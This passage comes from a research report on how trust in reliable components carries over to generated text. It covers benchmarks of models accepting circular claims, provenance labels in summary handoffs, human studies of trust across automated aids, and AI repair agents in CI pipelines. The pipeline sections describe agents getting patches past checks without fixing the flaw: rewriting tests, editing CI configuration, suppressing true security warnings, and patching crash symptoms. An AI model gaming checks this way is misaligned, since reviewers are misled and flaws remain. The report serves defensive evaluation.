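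The main experiment cannot show how the five careful models succeeded, because the weak-origin pages differ from the controls in both wording and links. A model could recognize a blog that admits to a hunch as a poor source without tracing any links. Jiao and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of page sets in one neutral style for the links-only test. The two sets in each pair differed only in two citations, which determined whether the claim rested on one shared origin or two independent ones.

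Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus changed their answers decisively. Haiku and Sonnet, which had almost never accepted a weak claim in the main experiment, rated most of the one-origin claims as established. They had evidently relied on the weak source's own wording to recognize its weakness, and would often accept a weak claim from a source that sounds authoritative. In a variant where the origin pages described their own figures as guesses, no model rated more than 4% of the claims as established, with either one origin or two. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Jiao and colleagues tested separately, did respond to the links alone, accepting 18% of one-origin claims and 99% of two-origin claims.

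A model can also identify the shared origin but not use it when judging the claim. In 100 one-origin sets, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified the single origin in 84 but called the claim established in 98.

The exact error rates depend heavily on which model wrote the scenarios. On the original 100, written by Claude Opus, the five OpenAI and Google models with high error rates averaged 67%. The same five averaged 31% on a smaller set written by o3 and 39% on another written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The commercial models still split into the same high-error and low-error groups, and the five in the low-error group made no such errors on either smaller set.

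Invented subjects also lack much of what makes real sources hard to judge, such as reputation, missing citations and conflicting accounts. Jiao and colleagues tested models on 20 documented cases of circular reporting, including a hoax about the inventor of the toaster. When given only pages that repeated the false claim, GPT-4o-mini presented it as established in 12 cases and Opus did so in 1. Opus's lower count partly reflects memorized information that some of the stories were false. With only 20 hand-picked cases, the test cannot show how common the problem is on the web.

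### What summaries lose and labels preserve

In many agent systems, the model that writes the answer receives another component's summary of the source pages instead of the pages themselves. Jiao and colleagues tested this handoff with four OpenAI models. Each model read the pages and wrote a short briefing for a teammate, then wrote the final answer from the briefing alone.

In a second version, the model also added a label to the briefing that classified the claim's support as independent primary sources, a single unverified origin, circular reporting or unknown. In a third version, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote both the briefing and the label. The table gives the results for the 100 weak-origin scenarios.

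| Model | Weak claims its own label flagged | Called established, own briefing only | Called established, own briefing and label | Called established, Opus's briefing and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o is the clearest example of a summary losing a claim's evidential status. It flagged 97 of the 100 weak claims when asked to label them, but when it wrote from its own briefing, it called the claim established in 76 of its answers. Since it missed only 3 weak claims when labeling, it must have been able to recognize at least 73 of those 76 as weak. Attaching the label reduced the 76 to 3. This also counts against a strict reading of the self-licensing theorem, because a verdict from the same model on the same pages corrected most of its errors.

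GPT-4o-mini gained much less. A label preserves a judgment through the handoff but cannot improve it, and GPT-4o-mini's label flagged only 23 weak claims. Even with the label attached, 73 of its answers still called the claim established.

Hu describes how an ordinary summary can drop the note that a claim was never verified. Even a careful model may then be unable to restore the note. In a pilot with 30 of the LaunderBench scenarios, neither GPT-4o-mini nor Claude Haiku called a claim established when every page kept its caveat. When the models received only copies that stated the claims confidently, without the origin, GPT-4o-mini called 23 claims established and Haiku called 5 established.

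With Opus's labels, none of the 400 answers about weak claims described them as established, and all 384 answers about the controls did. Opus may have found the scenarios easier to label because it had written them. But gpt-5-mini, a much cheaper model, also labelled all 100 weak claims correctly, and its labels again reduced the count to 0 of 400.

A label written as a fixed English sentence worked as well as a structured data field with the same content. When Opus wrote a free-form briefing that had to explain how the claim was grounded, every weak claim was still rejected, but only 344 of the 384 controls were accepted, because Opus sometimes added doubts of its own. A label avoids this because it passes on the judgment without rewording it. Supplying the raw evidence was less effective. GPT-4o-mini called 22 of 30 weak claims established when given the pages and a full map of the citations,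 but none when told what type of source the claims rested on.

The answering models also followed the labels when they were wrong. Jiao and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini label the scenarios, and it wrongly marked 41 of the weak claims as independently supported. The four answering models then called the claim established in 159 of the 164 answers that had a wrong label, and in none of the 236 that had a correct one. The models were instructed to take the label into account and had no pages to compare it with, so they had little basis for rejecting it.

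The label is a generator's output in a field that later components rely on, which Romanchuk and Bondar's rule forbids. Relying on it is reasonable in this experiment because the experimenters knew the right answers and measured the labeller against them. A team that adds a "verified" field and lets an untested model fill it in could make trust laundering worse, since a wrong label led to a wrong answer 97% of the time.

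The labels covered only whether a claim had independent support. They also had no option for a single sound source that other pages repeat, so Jiao and colleagues added a count of independent sources to the version they released. Correct labeling also requires knowing which page copied which. The benchmark showed every citation, but on the open web a system would often have to infer copying from dates and similar wording.

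Jiao and colleagues collected their answers in June and July 2026, when several of the models were already old. The benchmark used Claude Opus 4.8, but Anthropic's examples now use Opus 5. Newer models may well lose less in their summaries, but a team would have to test the models it uses to find out.

Each handoff in Jiao and colleagues' experiment also carried only one claim. The scanner report has four statements with different origins, so it would need four labels, and a summarizing model would have to keep each label with the right statement. If the model merged the cause and the severity into one sentence, neither label would fit that sentence. The same problem would arise with a provenance record, which is structured data attached to a claim to state its source and checks, whenever a model rewrites the text around it.

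## Why readers extend their trust from a detector to a text

Labels can show readers a claim's evidential status, but they help only if readers then trust the scanner and the model to different degrees. Psychologists studied a version of this problem long before language models could write explanations, by giving people several automated aids of unequal quality and measuring whether trust in one aid depended on how well another worked.

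### Judging each aid or the whole system

A person with component-specific trust judges each aid by its own record, so when one aid fails, trust in the others stays the same. A person with system-wide trust forms one impression of the whole system and applies it to every part.

Suppose a scanner's alerts are right 95% of the time and a model's explanations of them are right 65% of the time (invented figures). A reader with component-specific trust who knew both records would trust the alerts at 95% and the explanations at 65%. A reader with system-wide trust might apply the average, 80%, to both, which is 15 points too low for the alerts and 15 points too high for the explanations. Under pure trust laundering, the reader would trust both at 95%. Averaging could explain part of the mistake, because it raises trust in the explanations, but it would also lower trust in the alerts.

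Readers can judge components separately only if they know which components exist. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, argue that people learn how a system divides into parts from its interface and from using it, and that the complexity of the software matters much less. A driver may think of adaptive cruise control as one function, for example, however many algorithms it combines. A dashboard that puts a scanner's alert and the generated explanation under one "Detected" badge may likewise look like a single component. Some readers would then extend the scanner's track record to the explanation without deciding to, because they wouldn't know that a different component produced it.

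### How one faulty aid affects the others

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people monitor two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants appeared to combine their experience of both aids into one overall value rather than evaluate each independently. *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), a journal article on the same question, used aids that were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, according to Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* In that study too, an unreliable aid lowered trust in a reliable one.

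With only two gauges, a faulty aid makes up half the system, so some distrust of the whole is understandable. Later experiments used more gauges, making the faulty aid a smaller part of the system. Rice and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment with four gauges, in which three aids were perfect and one was not. Participants had no tracking task, and the faulty aid missed problems instead of raising false alarms. Trust was still system-wide. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) also used four gauges, with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Giving participants information and feedback about the aids improved their overall performance, but how often they agreed with each aid still suggested largely system-wide trust. A 2013 experiment used eight gauges, only one of which could have a faulty aid, and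 again found system-wide trust. False alarms spread distrust more than misses did.

Rice and colleagues then looked for the effect outside the laboratory task. They asked 94 people to imagine a four-hour flight and told some of them that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Those participants also reported less trust in devices such as the autopilot and the landing gear, although they were told nothing about how well these worked. In a second survey, 120 people imagined a rental car, and a faulty low-fuel light likewise reduced trust in the car's other devices. People who felt more negative about failing automation lost more trust in the other devices, while age, income and education did not predict the loss.

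The surveys are weaker evidence than the gauge experiments because the device failures were imaginary, and because a passenger who learns that one device has malfunctioned has some reason to doubt the airline's maintenance of the others. In the gauge tasks, people could watch each aid succeed or fail, so they had better grounds for telling the aids apart, but they still only partly distinguished between them.

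However, these experiments mostly show a bad component reducing trust in a good one, whereas trust laundering in the scanner report requires the good component to increase trust in the bad one. Presenting the scanner and the model as one product does risk the effect in the experiments, since a developer who notices an absurd explanation from the model might start to ignore the scanner's alerts.

### When a reliable component raises trust in another

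If people hold one overall level of trust for a system, that level must be too high for its worst part. But other research suggests that people don't always average. Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, had people carry out simulated searches of an office building with two aids of mixed reliability. Each aid's reliability affected trust in the other, but the size and even the direction of the effect depended on whether participants believed they were working with two humans, two similar robots or two different ones. Lopez and colleagues note that, in Ross's results, a reliable aid could seem more trustworthy beside an unreliable one, which is a contrast effect, the opposite of averaging.

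People also differ in how one automated system affects their view of another. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) summarizes a study by Chung and Yang in which participants rated one automated teammate in the presence of another. Some participants' ratings moved towards the other teammate's level (assimilation), some moved away from it (contrast), and some showed no bias. Assimilation was more common than contrast. A good scanner might therefore make some readers too trusting of the text beside it and others too suspicious, with the first group probably larger.

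An experiment with two robots provides the most direct evidence that trust in one component can raise trust in another. In *Investigating Cross-Agent Trust Transfer*, Hei, Gioumatzidou and colleagues (2026) had people complete three drawing tasks in which a humanoid robot gave accurate or inaccurate advice and a reliable or unreliable robotic arm did the drawing. Accurate advice increased trust in both the adviser and the arm. Inaccurate advice did not change trust in the arm. The arm's reliability had no significant effect on how closely people followed the advice.

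The order of the robots resembles that of the scanner report, where a dependable step comes before one of unknown quality. But some of the added trust in the arm may have been reasonable, since good advice can improve a drawing. The finding also comes from a five-page conference paper about robots that draw, so it isn't a sound basis for estimating the size of the effect in security reports.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy carry over from one task to another. In their preregistered experiment, 240 participants each worked with the same simulated AI on three tasks, in random order, with ten trials per task. The experimenters fixed the AI's accuracy at 30% for finding grammatical errors, 60% for planning trips and 90% for answering questions about pictures. On each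 trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Someone who finished the picture questions thinking the AI was right 90% of the time would thus start the grammar task with an estimate 12 to 16 points higher than someone who finished at 50%. Yet the AI was right in only 3 of the 10 grammar trials for both.

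Part of this pattern could reflect some people giving high ratings throughout. But the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted participants' starting belief in the next task, as long as the analysis left out what they had concluded from that accuracy. The order of the tasks was random, so a habit of giving high ratings can't easily explain this result.

A person who knows nothing about an AI's travel planning may reasonably take its performance on other tasks as weak evidence of its general quality, so Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in treating any carry-over of trust between unrelated tasks as irrational. The carry-over becomes harmful when people act on it and correct it slowly, and the experiment found both. People's belief in the AI's accuracy strongly predicted whether they delegated the decision to it, and within a task they revised that belief about half as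 fast as Bayes' rule requires. People who felt sure of their own ability delegated less than others with the same belief in the AI. This suggests that a developer who doesn't know the login code would be more likely to accept the model's account of it than one who does.

In this experiment, one AI did several jobs, whereas the scanner and the model are different programs. Trust might carry over less for readers who know that, but it could carry over just as much for readers who see one product with one name.

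### Advice in breast imaging

Medicine offers better evidence on what people do with a machine's interpretation. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, contrasts laboratory analysers and monitors, which give clinicians data to interpret, with AI systems, which supply the interpretation. The scanner report also shifts from data to interpretation where the model's text begins.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The ratings used BI-RADS, the standard scale for how strongly a breast image suggests cancer. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even among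 the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

This experiment is relevant to trust laundering because the radiologists saw the system give correct suggestions before it misled them. But all of them saw the correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much that record influenced them. Some might have deferred to a computer's suggestion anyway. The radiologists were also trusting the same system on the same task, whereas a developer who believes a model's account of the login code because the scanner has a good record is extending trust to a different system doing a different task.

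*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment without the early run. Twenty radiology residents read descriptions of 15 fictional breast-imaging cases. ChatGPT had written the cases, and two radiologists had checked and edited each one. Each description came with an "AI estimated malignancy risk", given as a percentage with a short interpretation. Every case had two versions, one with an estimate that agreed with the radiologists' assessment and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of a case.

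The residents recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 84.0% of cases when the estimate was correct and 67.3% when it was wrong. Nearly all of the difference came from residents in their first three years.

| Residents | Right next step, right estimate | Right next step, wrong estimate | Median trust in right estimates (1–5) | Median trust in wrong estimates (1–5) |
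|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage (10) | 77.3% | 45.3% | 4 | 3 |
| Advanced (10) | 90.7% | 89.3% | 5 | 1 |

The result was worst for cancers. Early-stage residents recommended the right next step 92% of the time when the risk estimate was right and 48% when it was wrong. Their trust ratings suggest that they often doubted the wrong estimates, but not enough to keep them from affecting their recommendations.

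These cases roughly resemble a true alert with a false explanation, since the description of the findings was sound but the generated interpretation beside it was not. A percentage may be especially persuasive because it looks like the output of a validated risk calculator. The experiment doesn't show whether the residents trusted the estimate because the description was sound or simply because the estimate was there. It also had no condition without an estimate, so the drop from 77.3% to 45.3% combines the help from right estimates with the harm from wrong ones. Right and wrong estimates came in random order, which suggests that inexperienced readers will follow wrong advice even without a run of correct advice before it.

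Experience protected the advanced residents almost completely, but the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study still made many more mistakes when the suggestion was wrong. The tasks differed, and the wrong estimates in the newer experiment were far off, which may have made them easy for a trained reader to reject. An experienced developer might likewise spot an absurd explanation of a vulnerability but accept a subtly wrong one.

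Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or limited studies, which don't establish how large or lasting the effects are. The same review describes a randomized trial in which physicians made too little use of a model's advice. They scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Readers therefore don't automatically trust fluent text from a capable model. Training people to understand AI doesn't fully prevent them from trusting it too much, because in another trial physicians with such training still followed a model's wrong advice.

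### Text that explains a score or an answer

In the breast-imaging experiments, the machine supplied a new judgment, but often a model only explains a judgment that another component has already made, which seems safer. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations help anyone use the judgment better. A conventional statistical model forecast a household's weekly electricity use. SHAP, a standard method, then calculated how much each input, such as the previous week's use, had contributed to the forecast. GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 turned the forecast and the contributions into prose.

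The same two language models also acted as the readers, making 2,730 judgments in five experiments. The results are therefore evidence about how one program responds to another's explanation, and only weak evidence about how people would respond. In every comparison below, the readers also had the underlying figures, so only the text changed.

| What the judge had to do | Right without the text | Right with the text |
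|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off a forecast was | 42% | 39% |
| The same, in a repeat that also tested unrelated text | 45% | 48% |
| Predict how changing an input would alter the forecast | 53% | 58% |
| Estimate the error after studying five examples, with or without texts | 36% | 40% |
| Recognize that a forecast came from corrupted data | 30% | 15% |

None of the first four differences was statistically significant. The repeat experiment included texts that described the forecast for a different week, and judges who received these were right 46% of the time. On a five-point scale, the judges' average confidence was 3.81 with no text, 3.95 with the real text and 3.90 with the text for a different week. The difference between the two kinds of text was not significant. The presence of a text, more than its content, seems to have made the judges slightly more confident.

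This increase in confidence is small and inconsistent, although Lukassen and colleagues emphasize it. In the first experiment, adding the text to the full set of figures produced no significant increase, and in the last three experiments confidence barely changed. The failure to recognize corrupted data is the more serious result.

For that experiment, the researchers altered the household's past consumption, making it too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones. The forecaster processed these false inputs as usual, and the language model described the result faithfully, without mentioning that the figures made no sense for the time of year. Judges who read the description called 85% of the bad forecasts reliable, compared with 70% for judges who had only the figures. They also called slightly more of the good forecasts reliable, 98% against 95%.

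A verdict of "reliable" was then weak evidence that a forecast was sound. By Bayes' rule, it multiplied the odds by 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.36, without the text, and by 0.98 / 0.85, or about 1.15, with it, which is close to no evidence. The forecaster's record on ordinary data no longer applied, and a fluent account of its reasoning made that harder to notice. A scanner that reads the wrong version of a file could fail in the same way, since a model would explain the resulting alert as fluently as any other.

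*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* asked people who had finished high school to judge an AI's answers to physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam. The problems were meant to be too difficult for them to check. Each person saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. The study divided participants into five groups of 25 according to what accompanied the answer. A reasoning trace is the text a model generates while working towards its answer.

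| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Explanation arguing that the answer was right | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Explanation with arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The paper concludes that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are right, but its figures support a weaker claim. Compared with no explanation, one-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by only 4. Full traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. People who read either were right slightly more often than people who read no explanation.

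The samples are also small. Each figure for wrong answers rests on about 100 judgments, so two groups could easily differ by 7 points by chance. Chance could explain both the 4-point rise with one-sided explanations and the 7-point fall with two-sided ones, which the paper presents as the best remedy. Even the gains of 14 and 15 points are of borderline statistical significance.

Participants' helpfulness ratings show more clearly that text can be persuasive without making readers more accurate. After each problem, participants rated whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and were correct 67% of the time. The cause could run either way, since people may call a text helpful because they have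 already decided to believe the answer. But feeling that they understood was no sign that the answer was right. Participants most often rated one-sided explanations as helpful, and a different model had written those after the answer was produced.

In this study, the AI was right half the time, and its answers appeared without a more reliable signal beside them. The scanner report adds a true alert to the persuasive text. To test whether the alert makes readers accept more false explanations, a study would need to show the same explanations with and without a detector's finding to readers who know how reliable the detector is. The two-robot experiment and the carry-over between tasks suggest that the alert might have this effect, but neither used a text that elaborates on a detector's result. Adding citations to an answer raises a similar question, because readers may extend their trust in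 the retrieved document to the answer.

### When people keep components apart

Some people do judge components separately. In experiments from the early 1990s that Lopez and colleagues review, Lee and Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurization plant with three automated subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. Participants' trust in one subsystem could change without affecting their trust in the others. These experiments lasted several days, whereas most experiments that found system-wide trust gave people about an hour or less with the aids. Practice may therefore help people tell the components apart.

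Professional experience may help too. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study by Lyons and colleagues in which 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator monitored four drones for errors and chose one for a strike. Four of the six scenarios included an unreliable drone, but its presence did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the others. With 13 pilots, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and Lyons called for replication. Giving the drones different names and suggesting they had different capabilities made no detectable difference, so the pilots' skill in spotting errors probably mattered more than the labels.

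Lopez and colleagues describe an earlier study in which participants worked with four drones that either looked alike or varied in colour, size and wing shape. Both groups showed system-wide trust, so making the components look different had also failed to prevent it. Lopez and colleagues suspected that people had noticed the differences but still thought of each machine as just another drone, so they tried giving components separate voices.

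In their experiment, 82 students used a simulated smart home to adjust the lights in four rooms. They could move the sliders themselves or ask a voice assistant to do it, which then announced whether it had succeeded. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had a different assistant, with its own name and voice, in each room. For 12 trials, every room worked perfectly. For the next 48, the living room lights worked 60% of the time. The students rated their trust in each room from 0 to 100 after each stage.

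| Room | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (became unreliable) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only in the living room, as expected if trust is component-specific. With one voice, trust in the other three rooms rose by 17 to 23 points. Lopez and colleagues interpret this as system-wide trust, because a failure in one room changed the ratings of the rest. But a single overall impression should have pulled the ratings together, and they ended up more than 40 points apart. The students with one voice evidently knew which room was failing. The rise looks more like the contrast effect that Ross found or, as Lopez and colleagues acknowledge, like students raising ratings that had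 started too low for lights that never failed.

The separate voices therefore kept trust separate but did not make it accurate. Students with four voices still rated three perfect rooms at just over 40 out of 100 after 60 trials. The number of voices also had no significant effect on how often the students used the automation. An interface that clearly separates a scanner's findings from a model's text might stop readers' trust in one from affecting their trust in the other, but they would still need to learn how far to trust each.

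In all these cases, people could see the failures. The pilots' task was to look for errors, and the smart-home assistants reported their own errors. Readers of generated explanations seldom get such feedback. If a developer merges a fix and the alert disappears, the second scan doesn't show whether the model gave the wrong cause. The developer will remember that the tool worked and may trust its next explanation a little more.

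## Generated fixes in automated software testing and release

A generated code change can go through more checks than most other text a language model writes. Before the change reaches users, a CI/CD pipeline can compile, scan and test it, and hold it until a person approves. Each successful check adds a green tick to the pull request. Each tick covers only what that check tested, but a busy reviewer can easily read the row of ticks as proof that the change is right.

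### One change from alert to merge

Suppose an agent receives the SQL injection alert from the scanner example, decides what caused it, rewrites the query and sends the change through the pipeline.

| Step | What it establishes | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The scanner's rule found a path from the web request to the query | The path can really run, and nothing on it makes the data harmless |
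| Diagnosis | Nothing new, unless the agent looked something up or ran something | The stated cause |
| Patch | Which lines changed | Those were the lines that needed changing |
| Build | The new version compiles | It behaves correctly |
| Repeated scan | The rule no longer finds the path | No such path exists, and the lookup still works |
| Tests | The program gives the expected results in the tested cases | It does so in other cases, and the tests ran the changed lines at all |
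| Review | Someone with the authority to approve the change did so | That person checked the parts that matter |
| Merge | The change is in the product | The flaw is gone |

No later step tests the diagnosis directly, even though it decides which lines the agent changes.

A pipeline can also start from a failed build. When a test that used to pass fails, this shows only that the program's behavior no longer matches the test. The agent has to work out which of them is wrong, and it can make the test pass by changing either one.

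Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026), in *From Assistance to Agency*, reviewed research prototypes and commercial products in which agents write patches and rerun tests, while people decide whether to merge. None of the systems came with guarantees about the agent's behaviour, so their safety depends on the surrounding checks and on the reviewers. Barnes and colleagues warn that reviewers may trust an agent's changes too much, but don't measure whether this happens.

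Agents sometimes edit the pipeline itself. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, examined 33,580 pull requests by five agents, from a dataset last updated in October 2025. In 2,383 of them, the agent changed the files that configure the pipeline. About 75% of automated runs succeeded whether or not the agent had changed these files, and Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their ordinary code. That conclusion seems too strong, because the edited files help determine what counts as success. For example, an agent can get a successful run by deleting a failing job from the configuration.

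### Deciding whether an alert is true

Many repair tools treat every warning as true and start fixing, according to *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025). In one of the paper's examples, the scanner SonarQube flagged a private field in a Java class as unused, and the documentation for the rule recommends removing such fields. But the class carried an annotation from Lombok, a library that generates code automatically, and the generated code used the field. Removing the field would have broken a working program. A later version of SonarQube makes an exception for this case.

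CodeCureAgent divides the work between two agents. The first reads the code and the rule's documentation and considers whether the rule applies, whether the developer might have broken it on purpose, and whether the warning can be fixed without breaking the program. It then classifies the warning as true or false. The second agent repairs true warnings and suppresses false ones, usually by adding a comment that makes SonarQube ignore the line. Ordinary software then builds the project, repeats the scan to confirm that the warning has gone and no new one has appeared, and runs the tests. If any of these steps fails, the agent gets the error messages and tries again.

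Joos and colleagues ran the system on 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects, using the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 mini. It classified 696 warnings as true and 304 as false, and 968 of its changes passed all three checks. One researcher then inspected 291 of the warnings, one for each rule in the sample.

| Agent's verdict | Warnings inspected | Verdict right | Verdict and change both right |
|---|---|---|---|
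| True | 191 | 186 (97%) | 170 (89%) |
| False | 100 | 81 (81%) | 81 (81%) |
| All | 291 | 267 (92%) | 251 (86%) |

On these figures, 205 of the inspected warnings were true and 86 were false. A tool that tried to fix every warning would have worked on 86 problems that didn't exist, or 30% of the warnings. CodeCureAgent tried to fix only 5 of these, but it also dismissed 19 true warnings. Joos and colleagues consider dismissing a true warning the milder kind of error, since suppressing it leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. That is fair for untidy code, but for a security flaw it is worse than doing nothing, because the flaw remains and the scanner stops reporting it.

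The automatic checks offer almost no protection against this error. A suppression comment removes the warning from the second scan whether or not the warning was correct, and it changes nothing that the build or the tests could detect. All but one of the 304 suppressions passed, yet 19 of the 100 that the researcher inspected rested on a wrong verdict. The three checks are much better evidence for a repair, because the agent has to change the code to satisfy the rule while keeping the program working.

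Even for repairs, tests may pass because the agent changed them. In one case, CodeCureAgent corrected how a program ends its lines of output, and a test that imitated Windows began to fail. The agent decided that the test was splitting the output incorrectly and rewrote the test. It was right, but an agent that had broken the program could also get the tests to pass by rewriting them. Reviewers should therefore check any edits to existing tests before they look at the results.

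These rates may not carry over to security work. About 88% of the 1,000 warnings were for code smells, SonarQube's term for code that is hard to maintain, and only about 1% were for vulnerabilities. The researcher who judged the verdicts also read the agent's reasoning while doing so, and persuasive reasoning could have made some wrong verdicts look right.

### What a closed alert shows

On 10 July 2026, GitHub made the agentic version of Autofix available to customers who pay for its security and Copilot products. This version repeats the scan after writing a fix. According to GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026), a developer assigns an alert to Copilot, which usually produces a fix in two to four minutes. The draft pull request contains the change, an explanation of why it closes the alert, and a list of the validation steps. The steps GitHub lists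 do not include deciding whether the alert was true.

If the agent has passed the username to the database as a parameter, a closed alert is good evidence that the flaw is gone. But other changes would close the alert too. The agent could delete the lookup, which would break the page. It could also move the query into code the scanner can't follow, or pass the username through a function the scanner wrongly treats as sanitizing it, and an attacker could still exploit the flaw.

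GitHub says the repeated scan "validates the fix works". The scan tests less than that phrase suggests, and it is the only check GitHub mentions in the announcement. A team that relies on it still needs tests to check that users can look up names.

The feature also covers alerts from other companies' scanners. The announcement states in one place that the agent reruns the original analysis and in another that it reruns CodeQL. These are the same for a CodeQL alert, but if the alert came from a different scanner, a clean CodeQL run would show very little, because CodeQL may never have reported the problem. The team would so have to find out which scanner produced the tick.

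### Patches that passed every check and were wrong

Studies of automated repair often count a patch as correct once it passes automated checks. Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, required a patch to stop the known crash and pass the project's functional tests. By that standard, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repaired 16 of 19 Java vulnerabilities, and the best system built specifically for patching, which used GPT-5, repaired 13. Experts have to read the passing patches to find out how many are actually correct, and that is slow work.

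DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on open-source programs containing 63 known vulnerabilities, most of which the organizers had planted. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) then gave the same vulnerabilities to two simpler agents as a baseline: Claude Code, in its August 2025 release, and MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent that searches the code and writes a patch. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025.

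Each agent received an input known to crash the program, along with the crash report. The automatic validation rebuilt the program, replayed the crashing input and ran the functional tests. Two experts reviewed the patches that passed and found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%) were wrong. A team that merged every passing patch would therefore have shipped a wrong fix about two times in five. Every patch started from a real crash, so none of these errors came from false alarms.

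Some of the wrong patches stopped endless loops by capping the number of repetitions, without correcting the underlying fault. Another blocked malicious links inside an archive file, as intended, but also rewrote legitimate relative links as absolute ones. A patch to an image library produced the wrong colours along edges. The functional tests covered none of these effects.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the cause and consequence of one wrong patch to mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. A compiler translates a Ruby program into simple instructions, which a virtual machine carries out. Both must use the same convention for passing arguments to a function. The compiler puts each argument in its own slot if there are 14 or fewer, but packs 15 or more into an array that goes in a single slot.

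In one type of assignment, a keyword argument and the assigned value take up two extra slots, so the compiler should start packing arguments into an array when there are 13 ordinary ones. One line of the compiler set the limit to 13, but a later line compared the count with 14. If there were exactly 13 ordinary arguments, they therefore reached the virtual machine unpacked. The virtual machine counted 15 arguments, so it treated an ordinary value as the address of an array, read memory out of bounds, and crashed.

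The crash report pointed to the virtual machine, where the program failed, so the agent added a check there that the value was an array. The crash stopped, and the patch passed. But the compiler still made the original mistake. Similar assignments to an array instead of a string still read out of bounds, because they use a routine that the agent hadn't changed. Worse, if the first argument happens to be an array, it gets through the new check, and the virtual machine treats it as the entire list of arguments. The program then produces a wrong answer without crashing. The mruby developers fixed the comparison in the compiler.

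SEC-bench, an older benchmark of 300 repair tasks, tests each patch by replaying a single crashing input. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 97.3% of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol. In 92 of the tasks, the developers had made their fix outside the functions named in the crash report, but 64% of the agent's patches for these tasks changed a function named in the report and still passed. This suggests that the agent often stopped looking for the cause once the crash no longer occurred, although a different location doesn't prove that a patch is wrong.

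Shen and colleagues also found that about a quarter of the agents' patches on SEC-bench closely resembled fixes developers had published years before. Some of the passes may therefore reflect memorization of those fixes, which would not help with a new flaw in a company's own code.

Newer models do better on the competition's vulnerabilities. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeats the baseline test with ten combinations of coding tool and model, using the versions current in February 2026. The models were Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 Codex, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro.

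| Agent | Vulnerabilities correctly fixed, of 63 | Passing patches that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 33 | 62% |
| Weakest combination (February 2026) | about 36 | about 60% |
| Best combination (February 2026) | about 45 | about 80% |

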